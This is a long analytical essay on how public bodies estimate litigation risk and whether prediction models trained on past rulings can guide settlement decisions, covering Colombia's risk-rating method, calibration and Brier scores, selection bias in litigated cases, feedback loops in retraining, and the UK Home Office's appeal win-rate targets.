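The method exists mainly for the state's accounting. When the chance of losing is above 50%, the body records a provision, a liability for the amount it expects to pay. Between 10% and 50%, it only notes the claim outside the balance sheet. The idea comes from international accounting rules, and Agencia Nacional de Defensa Jurídica del Estado's *Circular 0023 de 2015* (2015), an earlier version of the method, based its risk rating on IAS 37, the standard for provisions.

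The provision is the whole expected award rather than the award multiplied by the chance of losing. To estimate the award, the lawyer multiplies the claim by the ratio of past awards to past claims, then adjusts for inflation and the time until a ruling. If courts in a field usually award 60% of what claimants ask, a claim for 100 million pesos produces a provision of roughly 60 million at a score of 50.75% and none at 49%.

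Lawyers can cross that line without changing a single rating. They may alter the weights when their experience of a case justifies it, as long as the weights still add up to 100%. For the lawsuits that scored 50.75%, raising the weight of the one low rating from 25% to 27%, and spreading the rest evenly, brings the score down to 49.6%. The water regulator recorded a provision of about 2.36 billion pesos for one such lawsuit. Two points of weight would have removed it. (Nothing suggests that the regulator's lawyers did this, and they left many claims just above the line.)

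Some bodies allow more discretion than that. Instructions published by UNAD, a Colombian public university, for the spreadsheet accompanying the 2016 method also let the lawyer change the numerical value of each level, provided the levels stayed in the same order. The Fiscalía General de la Nación's *Guía metodológica para la calificación del riesgo procesal*, which applies to the lawyers who defend the prosecutor's office, lets a lawyer who has lost at first instance reweight the criteria if he expects a higher court to reverse the ruling. It is sensible to allow for expertise in this way, but two competent lawyers could give the same file quite different probabilities.

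A public body's finances can also influence the estimate. Bustos Mendoza and Ramírez Rodriguez (2024), in *Metodología para la actualización del pasivo contingente*, instruct staff at Colombia's competition and consumer regulator to check that provisions do not threaten its financial viability. If a claim exceeds the regulator's means, its legal and finance offices consider recording it off the balance sheet or revising the share they expect to pay, although a court would not normally award less because the defendant's finances look weak.

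The lawyer calculates the score only after deciding to recommend a settlement. The committee then reviews the analysis and can approve or reject the recommendation, whatever the score. But Bustos Mendoza and Ramírez Rodriguez require the lawyer to put the risk level in the file that goes to the committee, so at that regulator the committee can see it, and 57.5% would probably make a different impression from 43.25%. The lawyer also has a reason to rate the claim generously, because he has already chosen to recommend settlement.

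The method is still in use. Unidad para las Víctimas' *01284 del 18 de junio de 2025* (2025) made it the only tool for rating the risk of loss at the agency that serves victims of Colombia's armed conflict. Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo's *Guía técnica para evaluar el riesgo de las demandas y procesos judiciales* (2026) keeps the same bands. A developer building a recommender for a Colombian public body would find that many of the body's lawsuits already have a probability of loss.

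### Learning from past rulings

A statistical system replaces the fixed matrix with a formula learned from past cases. For each case, its builders record an input and a label. The input is whatever someone could know before the ruling, such as the type of claim, the court and the documents. The label is the recorded answer, usually who won. The system adjusts its formula until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the builders then test it on cases not used in training. Its output may be a prediction of who will win, a probability, an amount or a written argument.

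According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, older systems relied on features that people chose and coded by hand, while large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, can take the case description itself as input. A builder can train an LLM further on a court's past rulings, or give it the facts and ask for a forecast without this extra training, a method called zero-shot prediction.

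Past cases can be hard to label as wins or losses. If a tribunal awards £12,000 of a £20,000 claim, someone has to decide whether the public body won. A developer could use lawyers' risk scores as labels instead, but the system would then learn to imitate the lawyers, including any habit of scoring risks just below 50%. Court rulings avoid that problem, but they exist only for cases that someone pursued to the end, so they are a biased sample of disputes.

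A test can also make a system look better than it is. Many researchers take the facts of a case from the published judgment, but the judge writes it after reaching a decision and may leave out facts that turned out not to matter. The judgment may also be in an LLM's training data. A fair test for a public body would use the documents the body held when it had to decide how to proceed, from cases decided after the model's training data ends.

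### Accuracy, base rates and calibration

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the predicted winner wins. It means little without the base rate, which is how often each side wins. If an agency wins 80% of its hearings, a program that always predicts a win for the agency is 80% accurate, even though it can't distinguish strong cases from weak ones.

For settlement decisions, calibration matters more than accuracy. A system is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a 30% chance of losing, the body loses about 30%. Suppose it gives 1,000 claims of £20,000 each a 30% chance of losing, and the body loses 450 of them. The system estimates the expected award at £6,000 per claim when it is £9,000, so every maximum offer based on that estimate is £3,000 too low. Its accuracy could still look respectable, because it predicted that the body would win these cases and the body won most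 of them.

A system can be calibrated without being able to tell a strong claim from a weak one, for example by predicting the base rate for every case. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average of (f − o)² across cases, where f is the predicted chance of losing and o is 1 if the body lost and 0 if it won. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

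Colombia could check its method this way. The water regulator gave at least eleven lawsuits a score of 50.75%. That is too few for a test, but the same combination of ratings must be common across the government, and the state should lose about half of those cases if the score accurately estimates the chance of losing. According to UNAD's published instructions, a lawyer can add a new rating to eKOGUI but cannot overwrite an old one, so the early forecasts should still be there. The resolution requires lawyers to update their ratings at least every six months, but it does not require anyone to compare them with the later rulings.

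### How well prediction works

Pre/Dicta, an American company, sells predictions of how judges will rule in civil cases. Its chief executive, Dan Rabinowitz, said in 2023 that the predictions were right 86% of the time, and 81% for newly appointed judges, according to Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule*. The system used about 120 data points, including the judge's law school, net worth and record when the lawyers came from large firms rather than small ones. Rabinowitz said it did not use the law or the facts at all.

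The article also reported that judges dismissed 58% to 59% of lawsuits against corporations. If the company's test cases were similar, always predicting dismissal would have been right about 59% of the time, and 86% accuracy would mean about two-thirds fewer errors. However, the 86% is the company's own figure. Axios mentioned no outside test, and no independent one seems to have appeared since. The company also did not say how well calibrated its forecasts were.

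An estimate that ignores the facts of a case would be of limited use to a benefits agency, however accurate it is. If two women brought the same kind of claim before the same judge, with lawyers from the same firm, the system would give them much the same chance of winning, even if only one met the conditions for the benefit.

Academic results are easier to inspect, but the older ones are now mostly of historical interest. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) briefly reviews several. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, beat simple baselines on a set of Chinese criminal cases without special training. Zero-shot forecasts for the European Court of Human Rights and Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court were promising but did worse than those from systems trained on past rulings. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (Shao et al., 2025) describes a study of Indian Supreme Court cases in which LLMs were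 better than the baselines at predicting the relevant statutes but worse at predicting outcomes. Language models have improved enormously since these studies, so the results don't show what a current model could do. The Indian result still suggests that finding the right law and forecasting the winner are different skills.

Two studies from 2026 have more careful designs. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) has a model predict how a particular judge answered the main legal question in a case. The model receives the facts, the question and a profile of the judge's approach to law, built from the judge's earlier opinions. The researchers hide the judge's name so that the model cannot rely on training data about the judge, and also hide whether the judge was in the majority.

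Each case appears twice, once for the majority and once for the dissent, with opposite correct answers. Without the judge's profile, the model gets the same input both times, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. Any accuracy above that must come from the profile. This isolates the judge's influence well, but it only works for cases that divided a court. Most benefit appeals are probably easier to predict from their facts.

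*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) uses 30 recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights. That is too few to measure accuracy well. A model that got 24 right would score 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The study concentrates instead on the quality of the model's reasoning, because a model can name the right winner for a bad reason. Reasoning quality is also closer to what matters for a public body. Law students and other language models assess the arguments, but both can miss an error that an experienced judge would catch.

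A benefits agency cannot learn from either design how often a predictor would be right about the agency's own appeals. It would have to test the predictor on its own files and report the base rate and calibration along with the accuracy.

### A predicted ruling and a correct one

Suppose the agency in the invented caseload buys the best possible predictor, which gives the true chance of winning for each type of appeal and is therefore perfectly calibrated. After some people give up, 73 of the 100 appeals reach a hearing, and the system predicts the winner correctly in about 60 of them, or 82%. Always predicting the more frequent winner would be right only about 51% of the time. The system's Brier score is about 0.13, roughly half the score from always predicting 50%.

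The same system predicts that the agency would beat the type B claimants, who have no lawyers, although the agency owes all of them money. The prediction is correct because the tribunal will usually decide these cases wrongly. The forecasts are already as good as the information allows, so nobody can fix this by improving them.

Predicting what courts will do is useful to a private client who wants to stay out of trouble, but people who have to apply the law cannot treat it as only a prediction. Some lawyers would object that there is no separate fact about what the law requires. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that by "the law" he meant nothing more than predictions of what the courts would do. But a judge deciding a case is not trying to forecast her own ruling, and a higher court that reverses her treats her ruling as wrong even though it was what a court did. A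 benefits officer applying a statute is in a similar position.

The predicted ruling and the correct one usually match when the law is settled and both sides put their case well. They differ when evidence is missing or nobody raises the point that should decide the case. The council with the unlawful savings limit would keep beating tenants who did not challenge the limit, and a model trained on those wins would predict more of them.

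The chance of losing can also depend on who the judge is. For lawsuits, Resolution 431 replaces the settlement policy criterion with one for procedural and outside risks. The lawyer must rate this risk as high if factors such as the judge's age, regional origin, politics or religion could affect the decision. MinTIC suggests giving the criterion more weight when a court generally rules against the government. Including these risks is reasonable when estimating next year's payments, but an estimate that changes when a case moves to another judge reflects something other than what the state owes.

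Prejudice is the most troubling problem with these estimates. Shao et al. report that the Indian study found gender and religious biases in the models' output. *Gender Bias in LLMs* tests for gender bias by giving models a realistic Czech divorce case, varying the facts and comparing how they propose to divide the children's time between the parents. Such a test can catch bias that the model has added. But if courts tend to disbelieve a group of people, a predictor that learns this tendency will be more accurate, and a public body that followed its predictions would fight those people hardest.

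A change in the law causes a different kind of error. After a new statute or a reversal by the highest court, a model trained on older rulings may predict the old result, while the tribunal follows the new rule. The forecast is then wrong, and new data will eventually correct it. When the law is unsettled, as in type D, there may not yet be a correct answer to compare the forecast with.

A good forecast still gives some evidence about legality, and a predicted loss is much stronger evidence than a predicted win. The public body usually has the files and experienced lawyers, so if it expects to lose anyway, it probably owes the money. It may also expect to win when it owes the money, especially against someone without a lawyer. In the invented caseload, the agency expects to win against 60 people, and it owes money to half of them.

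## What past cases leave out

A system that learns from rulings has no direct evidence about disputes that ended without one. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) covers 102,721 civil cases from American federal and state courts. Plaintiffs won 22% of them and lost 44%, counting dismissals as losses, and the other 34% settled. If settlements are excluded, plaintiffs won one case in three. But the settlements may include many of the best claims, and the sample leaves out people who accepted a refusal and never sued.

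If disputes dropped out at random before a ruling, the rulings would be a fair sample of all disputes. The best-known argument that they don't is more than forty years old.

### Why close cases go to trial

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) treats each dispute as a point on a line. In a negligence case, the point might show how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is another point on the line, y*. The plaintiff wins every case at or beyond y* and loses the rest.

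The parties do not know the true position of their case, y. Each estimates it with some error:

plaintiff's estimate = y + e₁

defendant's estimate = y + e₂

The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each side knows it may be mistaken, so it turns its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win. The case goes to trial if the earlier condition for a bargain fails, that is, if (r − p)V > K + L, although Priest and Klein also allow for the cost of settling.

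With combined legal costs of £5,000, the £20,000 claim goes to trial only if the two sides' views of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 25 percentage points. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) gives figures that show when this is likely. If the plaintiff's estimate of the facts falls exactly on the legal standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation lower, the plaintiff puts her chance at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, so they go to trial. If both estimates shift two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, the chances become 2.2% and 0.1%, and the case settles. The parties disagree about the facts as much as before, but both now expect the defendant to win.

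Clear cases settle, so most of the disputes that reach trial are close to the legal standard. As the parties' errors in judging a case's strength shrink towards zero, the plaintiff's win rate at trial approaches 50%, whatever the mix of strong and weak claims among all disputes. An agency that wrongly refused nine claimants in ten could then have the same win rate at trial as one that wrongly refused one in ten.

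This result depends on the assumptions that both sides know the legal standard, care only about the expected amount of money, settle whenever a deal would benefit both, and have the same amount at stake. If the defendant has more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain, the model predicts that plaintiffs will win less than half of trials. That matters for public bodies because a ruling against an agency's policy may cause it to lose thousands of other cases. The agency therefore has a reason to settle the cases it might lose, and its win rate in the rest will look good.

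Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that the 50% limit follows from the original assumptions and from some weaker ones. But real litigation is probably far from the limit. Priest and Klein inferred a 99% settlement rate because only 1% of American cases reached trial. Judges end many of the others by ruling on motions, and Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at about two-thirds in the United States and often at 20% or less elsewhere. There is therefore no reason to expect a benefits agency to win half its hearings, or to treat a different win rate as suspicious in itself.

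### When one side knows more

In later models, one party has better information. In a "screening" model, the defendant knows how strong the plaintiff's case is, but the plaintiff does not. The plaintiff makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, which defendants who expect to lose accept and those with good defences refuse. Plaintiffs therefore win a smaller share of trials than they would if every dispute went to trial.

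A public body often knows more than the claimant, since it made the decision, holds the file and has seen thousands of similar claims. If it settles the cases it expects to lose and fights the rest, a high win rate mainly shows that it can recognize a losing case.

Researchers can rarely compare settled cases with tried ones, but Studdert and Mello did so for medical malpractice claims. Experts reviewed the files and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Klerman and Lee report that 10% of the claims involving an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. Valid claims would therefore be underrepresented in a predictor's training data if it came only from these trials. Selection appears weaker in a set of New York injury cases, where settlements had almost the same average and spread as the expected value of trial awards.

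Selection is usually only partial, so win rates can still carry some information. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argued that under a wide range of plausible conditions, plaintiffs win more trials when the law moves in their favour. There is also some evidence that win rates respond to the strength of the underlying claims. Siegelman and Donohue expected job discrimination suits to be weaker in recessions, because people who cannot find new work are more likely to sue. They found that plaintiffs did win less often during recessions.

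Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, considers this too optimistic. One of his examples works with the figures from the £20,000 claim, where the claimant's costs are £2,000 and the body's are £3,000. The body knows the strength of each claim, but the claimants know only the overall mix. A change in the law then improves many of the weakest claims:

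| Claimant's chance at a hearing | Share of claims before | Share of claims after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 in 12 | 1 in 12 |
| 50% | 4 in 12 | 7 in 12 |
| 80% | 4 in 12 | 4 in 12 |

Before the change, a claimant does best by demanding £19,000. The body accepts only when her chance of winning is 80%, so claimants in the other two groups go to a hearing and win 35% of the time. After the change, £13,000 is the better demand, because the body will also accept it from the enlarged middle group. Only the weakest claims now reach a hearing, and claimants win 20% of them. The body's win rate has therefore risen from 65% to 80%, even though the law has become less favourable to it.

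Klerman and Lee's conditions rule this example out. Gelbach replies that nobody can easily tell from the data whether those conditions hold. One of them is true of a normal distribution of disputes but false of another bell curve that looks almost identical. An auditor who sees an agency's win rate change should therefore read some of the case files before deciding what caused it.

### The American government in court

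The models so far begin after a dispute has started. Eisenberg and Farber (1999), in *The Government as Litigant*, also modelled the decision to sue. They argued that the federal government is cheaper to defend than a private party because it has salaried lawyers and no business to lose. It also tends to face smaller awards. Cheap defence makes the government more willing to go to trial, and so a less attractive target. People with weak claims should be less likely to sue it, so those who do sue should win more often.

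To test this, Eisenberg and Farber needed areas where similar law applied to public and private defendants, and chose personal injury and job discrimination. They used about 350,000 cases that plaintiffs filed in federal courts between 1979 and 1991:

| | Private parties only | Government as defendant | Government as plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal injury: share of cases tried | 5.9% | 10.1% | None |
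| Personal injury: plaintiff's win rate at trial | 47.1% | 49.6% | None |
| Job discrimination: share of cases tried | 11.6% | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| Job discrimination: plaintiff's win rate at trial | 26.0% | 15.6% | 42.8% |

The results matched five of the model's six predictions. As a plaintiff, the government could choose strong cases from thousands of complaints, and it won far more often than private plaintiffs. As a defendant, it went to trial more often and did slightly worse in personal injury cases, although the difference in win rates was barely distinguishable from chance after adjusting for the type of case, the year and the court. In the published version, Eisenberg and Farber (2003) extended the sample to about 474,000 cases and again found broad support for the model.

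The exception is the most useful result for judging a public body by its win rate. The government won 84% of its job discrimination trials as a defendant, compared with 74% for private employers. Eisenberg and Farber suspected that the government attracted weak claims. People sued it for discrimination more than three times as often per worker as they sued other employers, while pay gaps by race and sex were smaller in federal jobs. The two also suggested that judges and juries may protect the government, or that its misconduct may be harder to discover. The 84% win rate is consistent with all three explanations.

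The study is old, and federal trials differ from benefit appeals. Still, its model implies that if drafting software makes it cheaper for a public body to defend its decisions, fewer people with weak claims will sue, and the body's win rate may fall even though its decisions are no worse.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Machine learning researchers use the term "selective labels" for problems like this, where an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. Bail is a standard example, because a court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal statement of the problem to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and a similar problem in medicine to 1983. In the medical version, doctors who give a definitive test to only some patients can misjudge how accurate their first diagnoses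 were.

Litigation has a further difficulty because a ruling is a tribunal's conclusion from the evidence it received, whereas whether a released defendant reoffends is a fact. Courts never decide what an agency owed to the people who gave up, settled or never appealed, and they may be wrong about the people they do hear.

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 disability claims that look the same in its database. It owes the benefit to 400 of the claimants, who are severely ill, and nothing to the other 600, whose illness is mild. Severe illness makes it harder to appeal, so only 20% of the first group reach a hearing, compared with 60% of the second. For simplicity, suppose also that the tribunal always decides correctly.

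| | Claims | Heard | Not heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owed | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| Not owed | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| Agency's win rate, actual or hypothetical | 60% | 82% | 43% |

A model trained on the 440 hearings would give the agency an 82% chance of winning each case. If the builders tested it on next year's hearings, it would appear perfectly calibrated. But the agency would have won only 43% of the cases that never reached a hearing. If the builders tried to correct this by recording each abandoned appeal as a win for the agency, the estimate would rise to 92% and become even less accurate.

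The error can also go the other way. If people with weak claims are the ones who give up, the cases that reach a hearing make the refusals look worse than they were. The hearings alone don't show which of these is happening.

An agency that had recorded the severity of each illness could give more weight to the 80 severely ill people who were heard. But as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains, an agency cannot adjust for something it never recorded. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that standard adjustments often fail even when the records are complete. For example, if an agency settles every claim of a certain kind, there are no rulings on such claims to reweight.

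### What a lawyer changes

A lawyer can affect whether a claimant reaches a hearing and whether the claimant wins, but comparing the win rates of people with and without lawyers does not measure this benefit. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* (2023), Charlotte Alexander's chapter in a Cambridge volume on legal technology, explains one reason. A lawyer whose clients usually win may simply be good at choosing clients.

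Suppose strong claims win 80% of the time and weak ones 20%, whoever presents them. A law centre takes 90 strong claims and 10 weak ones and wins 74% overall. Another 100 people, 40 with strong claims and 60 with weak ones, appeal without a lawyer and win 44%. Lawyers seem to add 30 percentage points, but the whole gap comes from the law centre having stronger claims. If the law centre took the hardest cases instead, the same comparison could hide a large benefit from legal representation.

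The large studies of litigation do not show how much a lawyer helps against a public body. Eisenberg and Farber did not directly measure the quality of counsel, although they doubted that it could explain their results. Lera and colleagues included law firms' past win rates in their forecasts. Adding more detailed information about facts, judges and counsel improved the forecasts for predictable cases but did little for the rest. Lera and colleagues also note that many American state court cases involve companies that sue in bulk and individuals without lawyers, and that some outcomes may be predictable because of who the parties are. Such cases can be easy to forecast even if the legal question is hard.

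The large difference that lawyers make in the invented caseload is an assumption. An agency or charity could measure the difference in real appeals by offering free lawyers by lottery and comparing everyone who was offered one with everyone who entered but wasn't, including the people who never reached a hearing.

### When the advice shapes the next model

Once an agency acts on a model's forecasts, it influences which rulings the next model will learn from. In the invented caseload, 73 of the 100 appeals reach a hearing if the agency contests everything, and it wins about 49% of them. If it instead follows a recommender's advice to concede type A appeals, which it nearly always loses, and contest the rest, only 43 reach a hearing, and it wins about 77% of them.

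The agency was right to concede type A claims, but the new rulings therefore include none of them. If the builders train the next model only on recent rulings, it has to predict type A outcomes from the other claims, most of which failed at a hearing. It may then advise the agency to contest type A claims again, and the agency would lose them until the data included enough new defeats to correct the model. Keeping the older rulings in the training data would prevent this, at least until the law changes.

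The mistake about type B would last longer. Each year the agency defeats most of the few type B claimants who persist, and each victory becomes another example of such a claim failing. If others hear about those defeats and give up sooner, courts will issue even fewer rulings that could correct the model.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on selected cases can take a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay a loan, but the lender accepts only the tenth of them who share a certain feature. The best version of the paper's very simple model would ignore that feature. Retraining on the accepted applicants, who all repay, instead gives the feature the greatest possible weight, so the model keeps rejecting everyone else. This happens even though the applicants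 do not change their behaviour.

Alexander worries about what such a loop could do to the law itself. Her example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2005. A woman sought child support from her former female partner for twins born during their relationship. The statute referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided such a case. The court reasoned from cases about other unusual families and ordered the former partner to pay. Alexander doubts that a prediction tool would have predicted this. A lawyer who relied on one might have turned the client away, and the court would never have had the chance to make the rule.

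Alexander's earlier research suggests that this can happen without software. Employment lawyers who had a low opinion of discrimination claims moved to wage claims, which were easier to prove, and people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. If prediction tools make lawyers more confident in the same judgments, the cases they bring will increasingly reflect how past cases were decided, which is what Alexander means by "endogeneity".

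She also gives the opposing argument, that better forecasts could help lawyers find types of claim that others have overlooked, or balance a risky case with several safe ones. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question. Part of her technical argument, that machines are bad at reasoning by analogy, is out of date. Lera and colleagues used language models to compare cases systematically, and the outcomes of similar earlier cases were their strongest predictor. But a model that finds good analogies may still forecast a loss if courts have rejected every similar claim so far.

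A public body's recommender affects novel claims less directly than a tool that claimants' lawyers use. If the recommender forecasts a win and the agency contests the claim, the claimant can still get a ruling, as long as she can afford to continue. The risk that she gets no ruling is greatest when both sides use similar forecasts, because her lawyer may drop the case for the same reason that the agency fights it.

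Alexander suggests training models on extra examples of novel claims that succeeded, and never choosing cases based on a forecast alone. The extra examples would lead a model to give unusual arguments more weight, but they would also distort its probabilities, so an agency should recalibrate those probabilities before using them to calculate settlement offers.

### What statistics can repair

Economists often correct for selection with a method that James Heckman published in 1979. It models both which cases are heard and how they turn out, so it needs information about the unheard cases too. Hylton and Kim (2023), in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, observe that researchers rarely have this information for settlements. Their alternative needs only appeal court opinions and uses the number of lawyers and the length of each opinion as proxies for litigation costs. It relies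 on strong assumptions about why cases settle and how errors are distributed, and it estimates the size of awards rather than who should have won.

A benefits agency is better placed than most researchers because it has a file for every claim it refused. To use Heckman's method convincingly, it would also need a factor that affects whether people reach a hearing but not whether they deserve to win. Distance from the tribunal might work, unless people in remote areas also have more trouble getting medical evidence.

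Another approach, also from Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose an agency assigns claims at random to two officials, and one concedes 40 in every 100 while the other concedes 10. Hearings from the stricter official's caseload show what tribunals do with some claims that the other official would have conceded. The approach does not help with claims that every official concedes, or with people who drop their claims whichever official they get.

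Experts can also supply the missing labels. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis, uses ordinary tests where the outcome is certain and, where it is not, expert judgments about what would have happened. An agency could ask independent lawyers to review abandoned appeals in the same way. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using past decisions as labels where experts consistently agree, or checking whether such agreement conceals discrimination. A public body needs that check because the officials who applied the council's unlawful savings limit would all have agreed, and a model that treated their agreement as correct would learn the limit as if it were law.

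An analyst who has no good way to fill the gaps can calculate how much they might matter. Helland and Yoon (2018) develop this "bounds" approach for litigation in *Multilevel Selection in Litigation Data*. In the disability example, the agency won 360 of the 440 heard cases. Its win rate across all 1,000 claims would be 36% if it would have lost the other 560, and 92% if it would have won them. The true figure is 60%, but the outcomes of the hearings cannot narrow the range.

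Valdrighi and colleagues apply a similar idea to retraining. Their method assumes a range of possible outcomes for each unlabeled case and trains the model for the worst of them. In a lending experiment, it performed almost as well as a model with access to every outcome. Its mathematical guarantee weakens with more missing labels and a wider range, so it would offer little protection to an agency that hears from few of the people it refuses and knows little about the rest.

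## What happens when the objective is to win cases

Suppose the benefits agency in the invented caseload buys a recommender and tunes it to maximize the win rate. The agency would win only 49% of its hearings if it contested every case. The recommender can advise the agency which cases to take to a ruling, though it can't change the law or the facts. The win rate counts only cases that reach a ruling, so this advice can raise it.

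### Choosing which cases count

The agency wins only 3 of its 30 hearings against the type A claimants, who are owed the money. Conceding those appeals would raise its win rate to 77%. Withdrawing the 30 refusals just before the hearings would raise it by the same amount, without the agency deciding claims or arguing cases any better.

When the agency withdraws a refusal, it takes back its decision in order to make it again. The appeal ends without a ruling, and the claimant waits for a new decision, which may be another refusal. If the agency conceded the 30 appeals instead, the claimants would get their £300,000. A recommender that optimizes only for the win rate would rate the two options equally, and an agency short of money will probably withdraw.

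The recommender can push the rate higher still:

| Appeals the agency contests | Hearings | Expected wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 73 | 35.9 | 49% |
| B, C and D | 43 | 32.9 | 77% |
| B and C | 33 | 27.9 | 85% |
| C only | 24 | 21.6 | 90% |

The agency gets its best win rate by contesting only type C, the claims it was right to refuse. If it concedes everything else, all 60 people who are owed money get it. But it also concedes the ten type D appeals, which depend on an unsettled legal question, so it pays £100,000 that it may not owe, and next year's claimants still don't know what the law is. If it withdraws the other refusals instead of conceding them, 70 people are left waiting.

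A fixed target distorts the agency's choices less than an instruction to maximize. The agency has to withdraw 16 of the 30 type A refusals to reach a 60% win rate, and 26 to reach 70%. It would start with the refusals it was most likely to lose on appeal, so the claimants with the strongest cases would be the first to go without a hearing.

Prosecutors who want a high conviction rate face the same arithmetic. Suppose a prosecutor has ten cases with a 95% chance of conviction and ten with a 60% chance. Prosecuting all 20 should produce 15.5 convictions on average, a rate of 77.5%. Dropping the weaker ten cuts the expected convictions to 9.5 but raises the rate to 95%. Adding a case raises the expected rate only if its chance of conviction is above the current average, so a prosecutor who cared only about the rate would take only the strongest cases. One who cared only about the number of convictions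 would take every case the budget allowed. The main difference from a benefits agency is who is harmed. When a prosecutor drops a case, the accused goes free and the victim loses, whereas when an agency withdraws a refusal, the person it refused is still without the money.

The agency could remove the reward for withdrawing by counting each withdrawn case as a loss. Withdrawing the type A refusals would then give it 32.9 wins in 73 cases, or 45%, which is worse than contesting everything. But it would then have a reason to fight all 30 type A claimants to win three cases wrongfully, and neither version of the win rate rewards it for paying them.

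### The Home Office's targets

The UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has set its officials targets for winning cases. When a refused asylum seeker appeals, a civil servant called a presenting officer usually defends the refusal before the First-tier Tribunal. David Bolt, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reported in *An inspection of the Home Office Presenting Officer function* (2021) that in November 2013 the department had told Parliament it expected these officers to successfully defend 70% of asylum decisions and 60% of other decisions. The asylum target was not especially ambitious, since the tribunal had dismissed at least 70% of asylum appeals every year since 2007-08.

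Newspapers gave different figures for the target. In its summary of a report in *The Observer*, EIN, a legal information charity, describes a 60% target for rejecting asylum claims. The spokesman quoted in the newspaper confirmed a narrower target of 60% for cases at court. *The Observer* may have reported the figure for other kinds of appeal, or the department may have changed its target.

In January 2014, the Guardian reported that the department also offered gift vouchers, cash bonuses and extra holidays to staff it rated "exceptionally effective". The Independent's *Shopping vouchers, cash incentives and extra holidays* cites a parliamentary answer saying that presenting officers in asylum cases had received 11 shopping vouchers worth £25 each since July 2012 for their performance at court. The £275 total seems too little to have changed many decisions, although the answer covered only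 the vouchers. The immigration minister, Mark Harper, said that nobody had received a voucher purely for winning.

Lawyers made a more serious allegation. Colin Yeo, a barrister, told the Observer that the Home Office sometimes withdrew from two or three of his strong cases in a week, just before the hearings, to hit its targets. James Packer, of the law firm Duncan Lewis, said that a fresh decision could take a year or more. An asylum seeker who was about to win would therefore go back to waiting without a ruling in his favour, and the department would avoid recording a loss.

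The Home Office denied that officers favoured winnable cases. According to The Independent, the department said that a more senior official had to approve every withdrawal, and that success at appeal was only one of several criteria for judging staff. Senior approval would stop an officer from dropping a case just to improve their own score, but it is a weaker safeguard if senior officials also want a higher win rate.

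The lawyers' evidence could also have an innocent explanation. An honest official who opens a file the day before the hearing and sees that the refusal is wrong should withdraw it, but to the opposing lawyers this looks the same as an attempt to protect a target. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how often the department withdrew refusals before and after it introduced the target, and how many of the people concerned then received asylum. Neither the newspapers nor the department gave those figures.

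Even if the targets did harm, they may not have been the underlying cause of bad refusals. The Centre on Migration Policy and Society (2014) regarded the rewards as an extreme expression of a "culture of disbelief", in which officials already tended not to believe asylum claims. On that view, abolishing the targets would not prevent most of the bad refusals.

### What the chief inspector found

Bolt's inspectors examined the work of presenting officers between November 2019 and October 2020. The tribunal had become much less likely to side with the Home Office, and in 2019-20 it dismissed only 52% of asylum appeals. The department told Bolt that 70% had been an "aspiration" and that it had referred to the figure only in 2017-18. That is hard to reconcile with what it told Parliament in 2013.

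One of the appeals directorate's priorities for 2019-20 was to raise the win rate, defined as the percentage of appeal hearings that ended in dismissal. This was also a personal performance goal for the managers of presenting officers. A spreadsheet let managers compare officers after adjusting for case type and region. The adjustment would reveal an officer who looked good only because of an easy mix of case types, but not one who withdrew the weakest cases within each type.

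Officers told the inspectors that using the win rate to judge individuals could "encourage adverse behaviours". Bolt does not describe a case in which an officer withdrew an appeal to protect a score, and several of the findings suggest reasons officers might not withdraw. An officer who withdrew a case on the day of the hearing might have to prepare a replacement from a reserve list on the spot, and one officer said it was much easier to run the original case and lose. Officers usually needed a senior caseworker's permission to withdraw, and could not always reach one. Some avoided the caseworkers who were known to refuse. The teams that had made the original decisions sometimes wanted to pursue a case they expected to lose, to get a ruling or learn how judges saw the issue.

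The link between withdrawals and the win rate was clearer at management level. The directorate planned to improve the win rate partly by reviewing selected groups of appeals and improving the process for withdrawing decisions. One manager praised the mailbox for reconsideration requests because it cut the backlog, gave people a better service and improved the win rate. By spring 2019, the Home Office had also reviewed 20,000 older appeals and withdrawn about 3,000 of them in a year.

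Those withdrawals can't have raised the Home Office's win rate by more than about three percentage points. In 2018-19, the tribunal decided 45,174 immigration and asylum appeals and dismissed 48% of them. If the Home Office had contested another 3,000 and lost every one, its win rate would have been 45%. A senior manager complained that the rate had stayed between 45% and 50% despite all the work.

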